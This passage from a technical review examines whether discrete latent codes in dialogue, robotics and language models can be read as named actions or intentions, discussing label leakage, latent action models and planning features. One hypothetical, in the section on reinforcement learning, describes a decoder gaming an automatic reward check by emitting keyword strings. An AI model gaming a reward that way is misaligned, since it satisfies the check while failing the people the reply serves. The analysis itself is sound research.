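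The normalised mutual information between clusters and labels was 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1, so Okcu and colleagues refer to the clusters by number in their measurements.

The score somewhat understates how well the clusters match the labels. If the labels were the four broad functions used elsewhere in the study, 12 equally common clusters could score at most about 0.72 under the usual definition, even if each contained only one kind of sentence. The labels were also unreliable. When the researchers compared them with 152 sentences they had labelled themselves, 91% of the "concluding" labels were correct, but only 32% of the "checking" labels were. But neither problem is likely to explain a score as low as 0.131.

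The sentences may also have formed few natural groups. K-means assigns every sentence to a cluster, whether or not the sentences form distinct groups. HDBSCAN, which can leave sentences unassigned, did so for 77.1% of them.

The numbered clusters nevertheless carried information about the model's decisions. Okcu and colleagues made the model choose a move immediately at many points in its reasoning. They defined commitment as the point after which the model's preferred move no longer changed. On average, this came about halfway through the reasoning. Cluster 10 contained 14.0% of the sentences at that point, compared with 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the same reasoning.

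Cluster 10 was also about one and a half times as common as expected where the preferred move changed, whether a good move replaced a bad one or the reverse. Someone who had looked only at the improvements might have named the cluster "correcting a mistake", which would have been wrong for the cases where the move got worse.

Okcu and colleagues did not test whether placing the model in a given cluster would change its decision, but they did edit its internal activity near the end of the reasoning. A small network could predict from that activity how decided the model was. Pushing the activity toward a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size, so here too a successful probe did not provide a way to control the decision. When the model was at least 95% sure of its move, adding a sentence that recommended its second choice still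 changed the preferred move in 62.5% of cases.

### Labels for part of the data

When categories come from human labels, the usual method is to label some examples and let the model infer the labels of the rest. *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard objective, which was developed for images. The discrete code is the label y, such as the digit in a picture, and a Gaussian variable z represents everything else, such as handwriting style.

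For an example x with label y, the model maximises a version of the ELBO:

F(x, y) = E_q[ log p(x | y, z) ] + log p(y) − KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z) )

The first term trains the decoder to reproduce the example from its label and z. The second term reflects how common the label is. The third penalises information in z, which favours using the label for any information it can supply.

For an unlabelled example, a classifier q(y | x) estimates the label, and the objective averages over its estimates:

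U(x) = Σ_y q(y | x) · F(x, y) + H( q(y | x) )

H is the entropy of the estimate, so the model earns a small reward for remaining uncertain. The classifier appears only in this second formula. Without a further term, it would learn nothing directly from the labelled examples, so Kingma and colleagues add α · log q(y | x) for each of them, where α sets the weight. The full objective is

Σ_labelled [ F(x, y) + α · log q(y | x) ] + Σ_unlabelled U(x)

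Labelled examples train the decoder to produce examples of each label and the classifier to recognise them. Both also train on a much larger set of unlabelled examples, for which no person has specified the correct label.

Suppose the reply "Do you need the address?" is unlabelled, the possible labels are "offer" and "answer", and F is −10 for "offer" and −12 for "answer". The classifier's estimate then gives:

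| Probability of "offer" | Average of F | Entropy | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11.00 | 0.69 | −10.31 |
| 0.88 | −10.24 | 0.37 | −9.87 |
| 1 | −10.00 | 0 | −10.00 |

The best estimate favours "offer" because the decoder assigns the reply a higher probability under that label. If the decoder's output doesn't depend on the label, F is −11 for both labels. A classifier that is certain of one label then scores −11, while one that gives each label a probability of 0.5 scores −10.31. Training therefore rewards the classifier for becoming less certain, even if it had learned the right answer from labelled examples.

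This is another case of posterior collapse, and text models are especially prone to it. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2016) found in *Variational Autoencoder for Semi-supervised Text Classification* that the method worked for images but failed for text with an ordinary LSTM decoder. They solved the problem by giving the decoder the label again at every word. Adding unlabelled text then made the classifier significantly more accurate than using labelled text alone.

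### Whether unlabelled data erode the label

Even when a decoder uses the label, it can change what the label means. In the example of the four replies about phone numbers and addresses, people might label a few replies as offers or answers. If a reply's subject is more useful for predicting its words, the decoder can predict them better by using one label for phone numbers and the other for addresses. The labelled examples discourage this, but thousands of unlabelled ones may outweigh them. *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) warns more generally that a flexible model of the data may make the predicted labels worse if its assumptions are wrong.

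In *Challenging the Semi-Supervised VAE Framework for Text Classification*, Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah (2021) provide evidence on how often this happens. They trained classifiers on up to 4,000 labelled texts, with or without another 10,000 unlabelled ones. People had labelled the film reviews in IMDB and the restaurant reviews in Yelp as favourable or unfavourable. The labels for AG News and DBpedia are topics. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first without and then with the unlabelled texts.

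| Labelled texts | IMDB | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 54.6 → 53.9 | 70.3 → 71.3 | 68.6 → 65.8 | 63.7 → 64.4 |
| 400 | 62.0 → 62.2 | 83.4 → 83.0 | 82.0 → 82.5 | 90.6 → 93.0 |
| 1,200 | 69.7 → 75.4 | 87.9 → 89.4 | 84.6 → 85.5 | 94.6 → 96.3 |
| 4,000 | 81.0 → 83.3 | 92.5 → 92.9 | 87.0 → 87.9 | 97.0 → 97.8 |

Unlabelled texts would be most useful when labels are scarce, but with 40 labels they helped on two datasets and hurt on two, and the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With 1,200 or more labels, they helped on all four. The table contains no clear case of erosion, but the unlabelled texts mostly strengthened categories that the labels had already established.

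Felhi and colleagues also simplified the objective by removing z and the KL term, so it no longer rewarded uncertainty. This apparently did little harm, since the simplified classifiers' accuracy was at most 0.2 points lower than the full model's and was 1.5 points higher on film reviews. Removing z left the label as the only latent variable, which could have led the decoder to use it for other information, such as the subject of a review. The 4,000 labelled texts seem to have been enough to preserve the label's intended meaning.

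These experiments measured only the classifier, so they show that the inference network kept the human meaning of a label, but not that the decoder would write a favourable review when given the label "favourable". A decoder can lose a meaning that its training data supplied. LIDM's intent 0, for example, started as a code for farewells but also came to produce apologies.

### Codes that are words

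Another way to name every code is to use words as codes. Gao, Bi and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Discrete CVAE for Response Generation on Short-Text Conversation*, with a vocabulary of 50,000 Chinese words. Their system chooses a word based on a social-media post, and the decoder uses that word's vector at every step of writing a reply. Gao and colleagues argue that the codes of Zhao and colleagues have no exact meaning because people interpreted them only afterwards, whereas a word has an exact meaning from the start.

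Choosing directly among 50,000 words worked poorly, so Gao and colleagues used k-means to divide the vocabulary into ten clusters of similar words. The system first chooses a cluster and then a word within it. Three annotators scored replies to 300 posts on a scale from 1 to 3, where "acceptable" means at least 2 and "good" means 3.

| System | Average score | Acceptable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
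| Gaussian latent variable | 1.60 | 47% | 13% |
| Words, without clusters | 1.59 | 59% | 17% |
| Words, with clusters | 2.03 | 73% | 30% |

The figures in the middle row are inconsistent, because 59% acceptable and 17% good would give an average of 1.76. Even with that average, the clusters account for more of the improvement than the words do.

Gao and colleagues also tested codes that did not correspond to words. BLEU stayed at 0.22, but the replies became slightly more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 0.24 to 0.20. Codes that corresponded to words therefore did not reduce performance on these measures and may have improved it slightly.

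The names are less informative in use, because a code word's effect depends on what the decoder has learned to do with it rather than on the word's dictionary meaning. In the printed examples, the code "play ball" leads to a reply about watching someone play, which fits, but "afternoon" leads to "I want to sleep too, I need to work tomorrow", and "this" leads to a compliment about a thunder god. All four printed code words also occur in the user's post, as expected, because Gao and colleagues first trained the system to pick out keywords from posts. A code may therefore indicate what the user mentioned more than what the system will say. Gao and colleagues did not systematically check whether replies fit their code words, nor did they replace one code word with another to see how the reply changed.

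### Extra information in a labelled variable

Research on concept bottleneck models has examined more directly how a labelled variable can carry unlabelled information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes such a model as a concept encoder, which predicts human-labelled concepts from the input, and a classifier, which predicts the final label from those concepts alone. People can inspect or correct the predicted concepts. Leakage occurs when these concepts contain information that the human labels do not.

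Suppose a model judges how polite a reply is, and a second part uses this score to predict whether the conversation is about restaurants or hotels. The scores are:

| | Restaurants | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Polite reply | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Impolite reply | 0.03 | 0.09 |

After rounding, every judgement of politeness is correct. If politeness is equally common in both kinds of conversation, it gives no information about the subject. But the unrounded scores reveal the subject completely. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage and defines it as

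I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it and Y the final label. If the four cases are equally common, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0.

Accurate concepts therefore don't guarantee accurate meaning. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example where the concept "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict that a person is male. According to the paper, such leakage can be hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect performance. The paper tests for leakage by comparing how well the learned and true concepts predict the final label, starting with the concepts least related to that label.

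Leakage also interferes with control. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that correcting a concept by hand can make a leaky model less accurate, because the correction supplies only the intended information. In the politeness example, changing 0.97 to 1 removes the clue about hotels, so the second part may predict the wrong subject.

A discrete variable has an advantage here because rounding removes the decimals that could store extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" models that predict the final label from rounded concepts. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage also happens with binary concepts, though it is weaker. Mistakes are one possible route. If the model wrongly marks some impolite hotel replies as polite but makes no such mistake about restaurants, then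 a reply marked "impolite" is more likely to concern a restaurant. This can happen even if the model is right about politeness most of the time.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports two proposed causes. The concepts may be too small a space for the information in the input, so the model stores the surplus in them, or the model may not keep the concepts separate from one another. A possible remedy for the first is to give the surplus its own variable, as Kingma and colleagues did with z. That can reduce the surplus stored in the label, but it also lets the decoder depend on unnamed information.

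Researchers have also applied concept bottlenecks to language models, and *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) reviews several versions. Text Bottleneck Models classify texts through concepts stated in ordinary language, which another language model often proposes. Other researchers have used concept variables to control large language models. The paper's own method learns concept dimensions inside selected layers of the model, rather than starting from a list of concepts, and uses summaries of those dimensions to make predictions. It works without concept labels, but researchers must again name the categories after training.

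### The circularity objection

If people label some replies as offers and the resulting code produces offers, the code is readable because people supplied the name. If the researchers swapped the labels "offer" and "answer" throughout the data, the model would learn the swapped names just as well. A system with labelled codes is therefore no evidence that training can discover intentions. Felhi observes that interpretable representations usually require annotated data, and that people have to repeat the annotation for new languages, tasks and subjects.

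A code named after a human label can still be useful, just as a cook can rely on the manufacturer's markings on an oven dial if the oven reaches the temperature shown. Labelling doesn't guarantee that a code's name is reliable, but this can be tested on new replies. A model trained on replies divided at random into groups A and B may memorise the labels, but it will be right only about half the time on new replies. If the label "offer" is accurate on new replies, the category corresponds to a pattern in the language that the model has learned to recognise.

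Such a test can fail even for a simple category. Felhi and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled film reviews and applied it to restaurant reviews, where it recognised favourable ones with only 59.1% accuracy. Guessing would give about 50%, and a classifier trained on restaurant reviews had reached 92.5%. Adding unlabelled film reviews and removing z raised the film-trained classifier's accuracy to 71.3%. Although the label "favourable" was the same for both kinds of review, much of what the classifier had learned about it applied only to films.

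Even if a code's category can be recognised in new data, the code may not control the output. Wang and colleagues did not report intervening on their planning tokens. They found that the model attended several times as much to cluster tokens as to operator tokens, but attention to a token doesn't prove that it determines the next step. A direct test would replace the multiplication token with the addition token before a step and count how often the model then adds.

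## Reading codes as actions or intentions

If a code bears the name "offer the address", an operator would like to select it and get a reply that offers the address. Calling the code an action in this sense is a prediction about what happens when someone sets it by hand. For a code k with the name N, the probability

P( reply fits N | code set to k, context c )

should be high in every context where the policy network might reasonably choose k, including contexts that nobody looked at when naming the code. It should also be clearly lower when the operator picks a code with a different name.

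The codes of the Latent Intention Dialogue Model (LIDM) vary in how easily they can be named as actions. Intent 34 produces a question about location in all three printed turns where it appears, so "ask for the area" is a promising name for it. No single action name fits intent 0, which produces a mixture of apologies and farewells.

### Messages that change nothing

Research on artificial agents that send each other messages offers a way to separate the information a code carries from the effect it has. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour.

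Lowe and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents on small games where they could exchange messages and choose actions. In one scenario, an agent's messages gave information about its next action but had no effect on the other agent or the outcome. They explain that such signalling can be a by-product of the task and the network's design. For example, if the same internal features determine both message and action, the two can be correlated even though neither agent uses the message. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) warns that a receiver may ignore even very informative messages.

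In a latent variable model, the policy network is the sender and the decoder is the receiver. A classifier that predicts the type of reply from the code measures signalling, but measuring listening requires changing the code.

Even a measure of listening can miss an effect if it pools all contexts. Lowe and colleagues give the example of a player who always knows the other's next move from its message and picks the best response. If the rewards change randomly each round, the best response to a given message varies too. Messages and responses then look unrelated when averaged over rounds, even though the player uses every message.

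Their alternative, the causal influence of communication, is calculated by trying each possible message in the same situation, measuring the mutual information between message and response there, and only then averaging over situations. The table applies this idea to a decoder with two codes, two equally common contexts and two possible replies, "yes" and "no". The values are mutual information in bits.

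| Decoder | Ordinary use | Random codes, contexts pooled | Random codes, within each context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the code, while the policy picks the code that matches the reply | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the code, but its meaning flips between contexts, while the policy picks at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the code with a constant meaning, while the policy picks at random | 1 | 1 | 1 |

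Only the third decoder has codes that an operator could use under fixed names. The second decoder would also pass a test of high causal influence alone, so reading codes as actions also requires checking that each code's name fits across contexts.

The original measure also weights each message by how often the sender would choose it, so a confident policy can make an effective code look weak. If a policy network gives one code a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the measured influence can't exceed about 0.08 bits, even if the decoder follows both perfectly. Setting each code with equal probability avoids this, provided that both are plausible in the context.

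### Actions inferred from video

Researchers in robotics have tried to learn codes for actions from videos that contain no record of the actions. Such videos are plentiful, while recordings with motor commands are expensive. A latent action model has two networks. The inverse dynamics model takes the current frame and the next one and outputs a code. The forward dynamics model takes the current frame and that code and predicts the next frame. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error.

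The inverse model works like the inference network of a dialogue system, and the forward model like its decoder. A policy network can later learn to predict the codes from the current frame alone. Researchers then use a smaller set of labelled recordings to translate the codes into motor commands.

Without a limit on what the code can hold, the inverse model could copy the next frame into it. *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023) therefore uses vector quantization, a heavy compression intended to produce codes that resemble the true actions. The paper notes that one code could correspond to different actions in different states. Quantization should reduce this problem by making the model reuse a limited set of codes across states.

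But compression favours whatever explains most of the change between frames, and the cause may be something other than the agent. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed this in a simplified model whose networks are linear and whose codes are continuous. The next frame is

o′ = o + q + ε

where o is the current frame, q the change caused by the agent's action, and ε every other change. If q and ε are uncorrelated with o, they prove, training amounts to principal component analysis of q + ε. This method keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

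Suppose a robot arm causes changes with a variance of 1 in one direction, and a passer-by causes changes with a variance of 4 in another. A one-dimensional code can record only one of them. Recording the arm leaves an average squared error of 4, and recording the passer-by leaves 1, so training produces a code for the passer-by. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the code recorded the agent's actions first when other agents caused smaller changes, and recorded the other agents first when their changes were larger. In the second case, no code size kept the irrelevant changes out.

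They also found that predictable actions tend to disappear from the code. If an expert always responds to a situation the same way, the forward model can predict the effect from the current frame, so the code needs to hold only the part of the action that varies. Similarly, in dialogue, if human operators always apologise when the database has no match, a decoder that receives the search result can produce the apology without a code. Codes learned this way should carry the most information about situations in which people respond differently, and the least about rules that everyone follows.

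*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) tested the problem with deep networks. The experiments used videos of four simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a humanoid, with added moving backgrounds, camera shake and colour changes. A standard latent action model did badly on these videos. Several changes to its design made a linear probe about eight times better at recovering the true actions from the codes, but performance in controlling the bodies at best doubled and remained poor.

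One of these changes, removing quantization, greatly improved the codes on videos without distractions but made almost no difference on videos with them. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that a narrow bottleneck can lead a model to encode the background, because the background may explain the change between frames using less information than the action does. They advise against quantization for real-world video.

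### What action labels repair

A small number of true action labels helped much more. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, labelling 1% of the data was enough for the code to capture the agent's actions, even with strong interference. Nikulin and colleagues labelled up to 128 of the 5,000 recordings for each body, about 2.5%, and trained the model to predict those labels from its codes. Performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 44% of what a system trained on all the labels achieved. The unsupervised methods used the same labels only afterwards, to translate finished codes into motor commands, so the timing of the labels also mattered.

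Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*. The same arm movement might be filmed in a kitchen and in an office. If a predictor can accurately recover the movement from each video's code, its two predictions are close to the same label and therefore to each other. The two codes then can't differ much in any respect that the predictor uses.

Labels are only a partial remedy, because any part of the code that the predictor doesn't use can still record the kitchen. Lee and colleagues' guarantee covers the whole code only if the labels have at least as many dimensions as the code, and Nikulin and colleagues used codes with up to 8,192 dimensions. Even with labels, their model's internal representation of each frame contained enough information to reconstruct the background. The labels made the action easier to find but did not remove the background,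 much as a labelled concept can leak unlabelled information.

Lee and colleagues also tested directly what a code contains. They took videos of a robot and edited copies in which a different robot made the same movements. They inferred a code from an original frame and the edited next frame, then gave the forward model this code and the original frame. If the code held only the movement, the prediction should have shown the original robot in its new position. Instead, the predicted robot looked like the edited one.

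The prediction's match to the original next frame was 7.3 decibels worse than an ordinary prediction's, which is roughly five times the squared error. Its match to the edited frame was only 1.9 decibels worse than that of an ordinary prediction on the edited video. The model tested, LAPA, uses quantized codes, so making the codes discrete had not kept the robot's appearance out of them. Someone who saw only ordinary predictions might have named such a code "move left" without noticing that it also determined the robot's appearance.

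Discrete codes can still be useful for training robots. In *From Pixels to Tokens*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) added latent actions as an extra training target for a robot controller built on a vision-language model. When the latent actions were inferred from images, the controller's average success rate on simulated tasks was 97.1% with discrete codes as the target and 94.4% with the underlying continuous vectors. Without either target, it was 93.1%. This result is compatible with the advice against quantization, because Lin and colleagues compared targets for a controller that also learned from true actions, while Nikulin and colleagues compared ways of learning the codes.

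The controller's codes are also an example of signalling without listening. The network that moves the arm receives the internal vectors from which the controller predicts its codes, but not the codes, so replacing a predicted code with another would not change the movement. In the kitchen robot of Arora and colleagues, by contrast, the instruction could affect the arm only through the text codes.

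### Steering a pretrained model through a codebook

A pretrained decoder can perform well without using the codes. In *Co-Evolving Latent Action World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) connected a new inverse dynamics model to a pretrained video generator and trained the two together. Soon a single code accounted for nearly all the data. Starting from an inverse model with good codes did not prevent this, but starting both networks from random parameters did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pretrained generator reduced its error by relying on what it had learned in pretraining, so the inverse model received no useful gradient. They solved the problem by freezing the generator for the first 8,000 training steps, which gave the codes time to become useful.

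Li and colleagues adapted the design of latent action models to text, replacing the next video frame with the next token. The main attraction is that reinforcement learning has a smaller space to search. At each step, the policy chooses among 128 codes instead of about 152,000 tokens. For a 200-token reply, this reduces the number of possible sequences from about 10¹⁰³⁶ to 10⁴²¹.

Because the decoder was frozen during reinforcement learning, the better replies are good evidence that it responds to the codes, but much weaker evidence that the codes have meanings people could name. The same code might make "however" more likely after one sentence and "blue" more likely after another, and training would not correct this as long as the rewards were good. Supporting an action reading would require inserting the same code at many points in different replies and finding an effect that people could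 describe.

### How reinforcement learning changes a code's use

Freezing the decoder fixes what a code does in a given context, but not what it usually does. The average effect of code k is

p(x | k) = Σ_c p(x | k, c) · p(c | k)

The decoder determines the first factor. The second is the share of the code's uses that fall in context c, which changes whenever the policy changes. Suppose a code produces apologies when the database has no match and farewells when the user is leaving. If half its uses fall in each situation, it produces equal numbers of both. If reinforcement learning then shifts 95% of its uses to failed searches, the code will produce apologies 95% of the time, even though the decoder has not changed.

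Something similar seems to have happened to intent 0. The printed dialogues of Wen and colleagues include three user turns that occur, almost word for word, both before and after reinforcement learning:

| The user's turn | Probability of intent 0 before | Probability of intent 0 after |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for Indonesian food | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Asks for Indian food instead | 0.59 | 0.12 or less |
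| Gives thanks and says goodbye | 0.57 | 0.19 or less |

The two upper limits follow because intent 0 is not among the three codes printed for those turns. In the two dialogues printed after reinforcement learning, intent 0 appears only once, with the apology about Indonesian food, so the name "farewell", based on its seed labels, would be wrong there. The policy now seems to use the code for fewer purposes, which may have made it easier to read, but two dialogues are too few to tell.

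A code can also keep its effect while the policy starts to use it in odd contexts. Intent 85, whose seed labels contained the words "help", "anything" and "else", still produces a question about whether the user needs anything else. After reinforcement learning, the policy gives it a probability of 0.19 in reply to "Okay, thank you goodbye". Its name would still describe the response, but an operator who took the code as a sign that the conversation was continuing would be mistaken.

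Changes in the policy can't alter a code's average effect if the decoder receives only the code, as in LaRL. But reinforcement learning that also updates the decoder creates a more serious problem, because it can change the text that a named code produces. For example, if the reward depends only on whether a reply contains the requested address and telephone number, the decoder could learn to produce "address phone address phone", with the right values filled in, whenever it receives the code named "give details". An automatic check would find both details and confirm the name, although the reply is no longer a proper sentence.

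Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving the decoder unchanged and including similarity to the human reply in the reward. A fixed decoder does not remove the risk entirely, because a policy can still choose latent values that were rare in training, as happened when one version of TCUP produced incoherent replies. The names given to codes therefore need to be tested again after reinforcement learning, using the contexts and codes that the new policy produces.

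### What an intention adds

People use "intention" for more than the choice of a single action. The philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* explains intentions by their role in planning. Someone who intends to eat out tonight has made a commitment that normally settles the matter, whereas a desire to eat out is only one consideration among others. The intention persists unless there is reason to reconsider it, and it guides further planning. The person looks for a restaurant, works out how to get there, and rules out plans that would make dinner impossible.

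For a dialogue system, these conditions suggest a test that lasts several turns. If someone sets the code to "book a table", the system should ask for the date and the number of guests, which it needs for the booking. If the user interrupts with a question about parking, it should answer and then return to the booking. It should avoid ending the conversation before the booking is complete, but give up the plan if the user no longer wants a table. A code that only produces the sentence "Shall I book a table?" can be read as an action, but producing that sentence is not evidence that the code represents an intention.

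LIDM cannot directly carry an intention from one turn to the next. The belief trackers process the system's last reply, but no part of the network receives the code from the previous turn. If two codes lead to the same sentence, the next turn is the same whichever code the system chose. The model can still behave consistently across turns because the belief trackers keep a record of what the user wants.

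Unlike LIDM, the recurrent dialogue model of Hudeček and Dušek feeds its codes into the state it carries to the next turn. A code's influence could therefore persist across turns, though the design alone doesn't show that it does. A researcher could test this by changing one code while keeping the words of the reply the same, then checking whether the system's later choices change, which they could not in LIDM.

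Bratman's standard of persistence arguably doesn't apply to the communicative intentions that Wen and colleagues describe, because what a speaker means by one utterance need not outlast it. Someone who says "Goodbye" has an intention without a plan for the next hour. But even a communicative intention involves a purpose. The purpose of asking "Which part of town?" is usually to find out where the user wants to eat, and the category "question about location" does not include that purpose.

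In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward and colleagues proposed a formal test for an agent's purposes. In simplified form, an agent makes a choice in order to bring about an outcome if some other choice would have been at least as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose a system earns 1 point for recommending a suitable restaurant and loses 0.1 for each question it asks. Its chance of success is 90% if it asks about the area first and 50% if it recommends at once.

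| Situation | Ask first | Recommend at once |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The system will learn the area anyway | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The conversation will last one turn longer anyway | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If the system is sure to learn the area anyway, asking no longer has an advantage, so the purpose of the question was to learn the area. Asking is still the better choice when a longer conversation is guaranteed, so the extra length was only a side effect. One can also test this on a working system by supplying the area in advance and seeing whether the system stops asking.

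The test requires a standard for what counts as better for the system. LIDM's first stage of training has no standard based on results for the user, since it only rewards fitting the replies that people wrote. Reinforcement learning adds one by rewarding replies that improve a dialogue's success. But the user's side of each dialogue is a fixed recording, so the user's answer arrives whether or not the system asks for it. The success reward therefore does not reward asking a question to get the answer, though a question can still earn reward for resembling the human reply.

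This may help explain LIDM's greedy behaviour after reinforcement learning. It also means that "ask for the area" could accurately name intent 34 as an action, but "wants to know the area" would be unsupported.

### Planning without a separate code

A language model can prepare for later words without a latent variable like LIDM's. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) propose two criteria for distinguishing such planning from improvisation and apply them to features found by sparse autoencoders.

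The first criterion is that a feature must raise the score of a particular later token when the feature is translated directly into the vocabulary. The second, causal criterion is that suppressing the feature early on must change the next token and at least one of the tokens between it and the later token, and must remove the later token from the output. If suppressing the feature has an effect only just before the later token, the model is improvising.

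Earlier research found planning in a rhyming poem by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model started the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. Nainani and colleagues gave a similar prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features met both of the study's criteria for planning, and the features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. Since the two models produced acceptable rhymes in different ways, a successful rhyme alone is not evidence that a model planned it.

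Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma solved. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one planned case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which required the number 1 near the end of a line. Suppressing a feature for "1" earlier in the line made the model close the bracket too soon, and the program failed.

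The base version of Gemma, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, the chance that all six would be planned tasks was about 1.3%. In one of these failures, the base model's features pointed to both a correct and an incorrect formula, and suppressing the incorrect one led the model to write the right program. Instruction tuning seems to have improved how the model chose between plans it could already form.

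The criteria can also give a doubtful result. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, Nainani and colleagues trace a plan for the "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the instructions, which apparently comes before any mention of tetrahedral numbers. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activity at "find" can't depend on which formula the task will need. Suppressing the feature identified as the plan did change the program, but that feature may favour "2" in general or affect the calculation in some other way.

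Strong suppression can also make the model's output incoherent. In another step of the same task, the model repeated the word "the" over and over, and Nainani and colleagues left the case unclassified.

A feature that meets both criteria comes closer to Bratman's account than LIDM's codes do, because it is active before the planned word and shapes the words leading up to it. The criteria don't test whether the plan would persist after an interruption. In the grid-world experiments of Okcu and colleagues, adding one sentence often changed a move that had been almost certain. A future token is also a very small goal. A model that prepares to write "1" eight tokens later may have no purpose beyond completing the line.

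### Intention as a technical label

Wen and colleagues could reply that "intention" is only their name for a value of z. Machine learning has many such terms, and LIDM's "belief trackers" don't imply that a program has beliefs. They give this reading some support when they remark that an intention is what the reinforcement learning literature calls an action. Used this way, the word is harmless, even if a value of z has no persistence or purpose.

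However, this reply rules out any argument that relies on the ordinary meaning of "intention". If every value of z is an intention by definition, then a network with random parameters already has 100 intentions. The claim that LIDM can "discover" interpretable intentions then means that training produces values of z whose effects people can recognise, which would still have to be shown for each code. The definition also can't support the paper's further suggestion that the distribution over codes "reflects human decision-making", because that is a claim about people and would require evidence that the operators who wrote the replies chose among similar options.

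Zhang and colleagues chose not to call their variable a latent action so that nobody would confuse it with the real action. Calling LIDM's variable a "reply code" would have prevented similar confusion. An operator who reads "intention: find out the area" may expect the system to remember the answer, use it, and stop asking once it has been given, whereas an operator who reads "reply code 34" has to look up what the code does.
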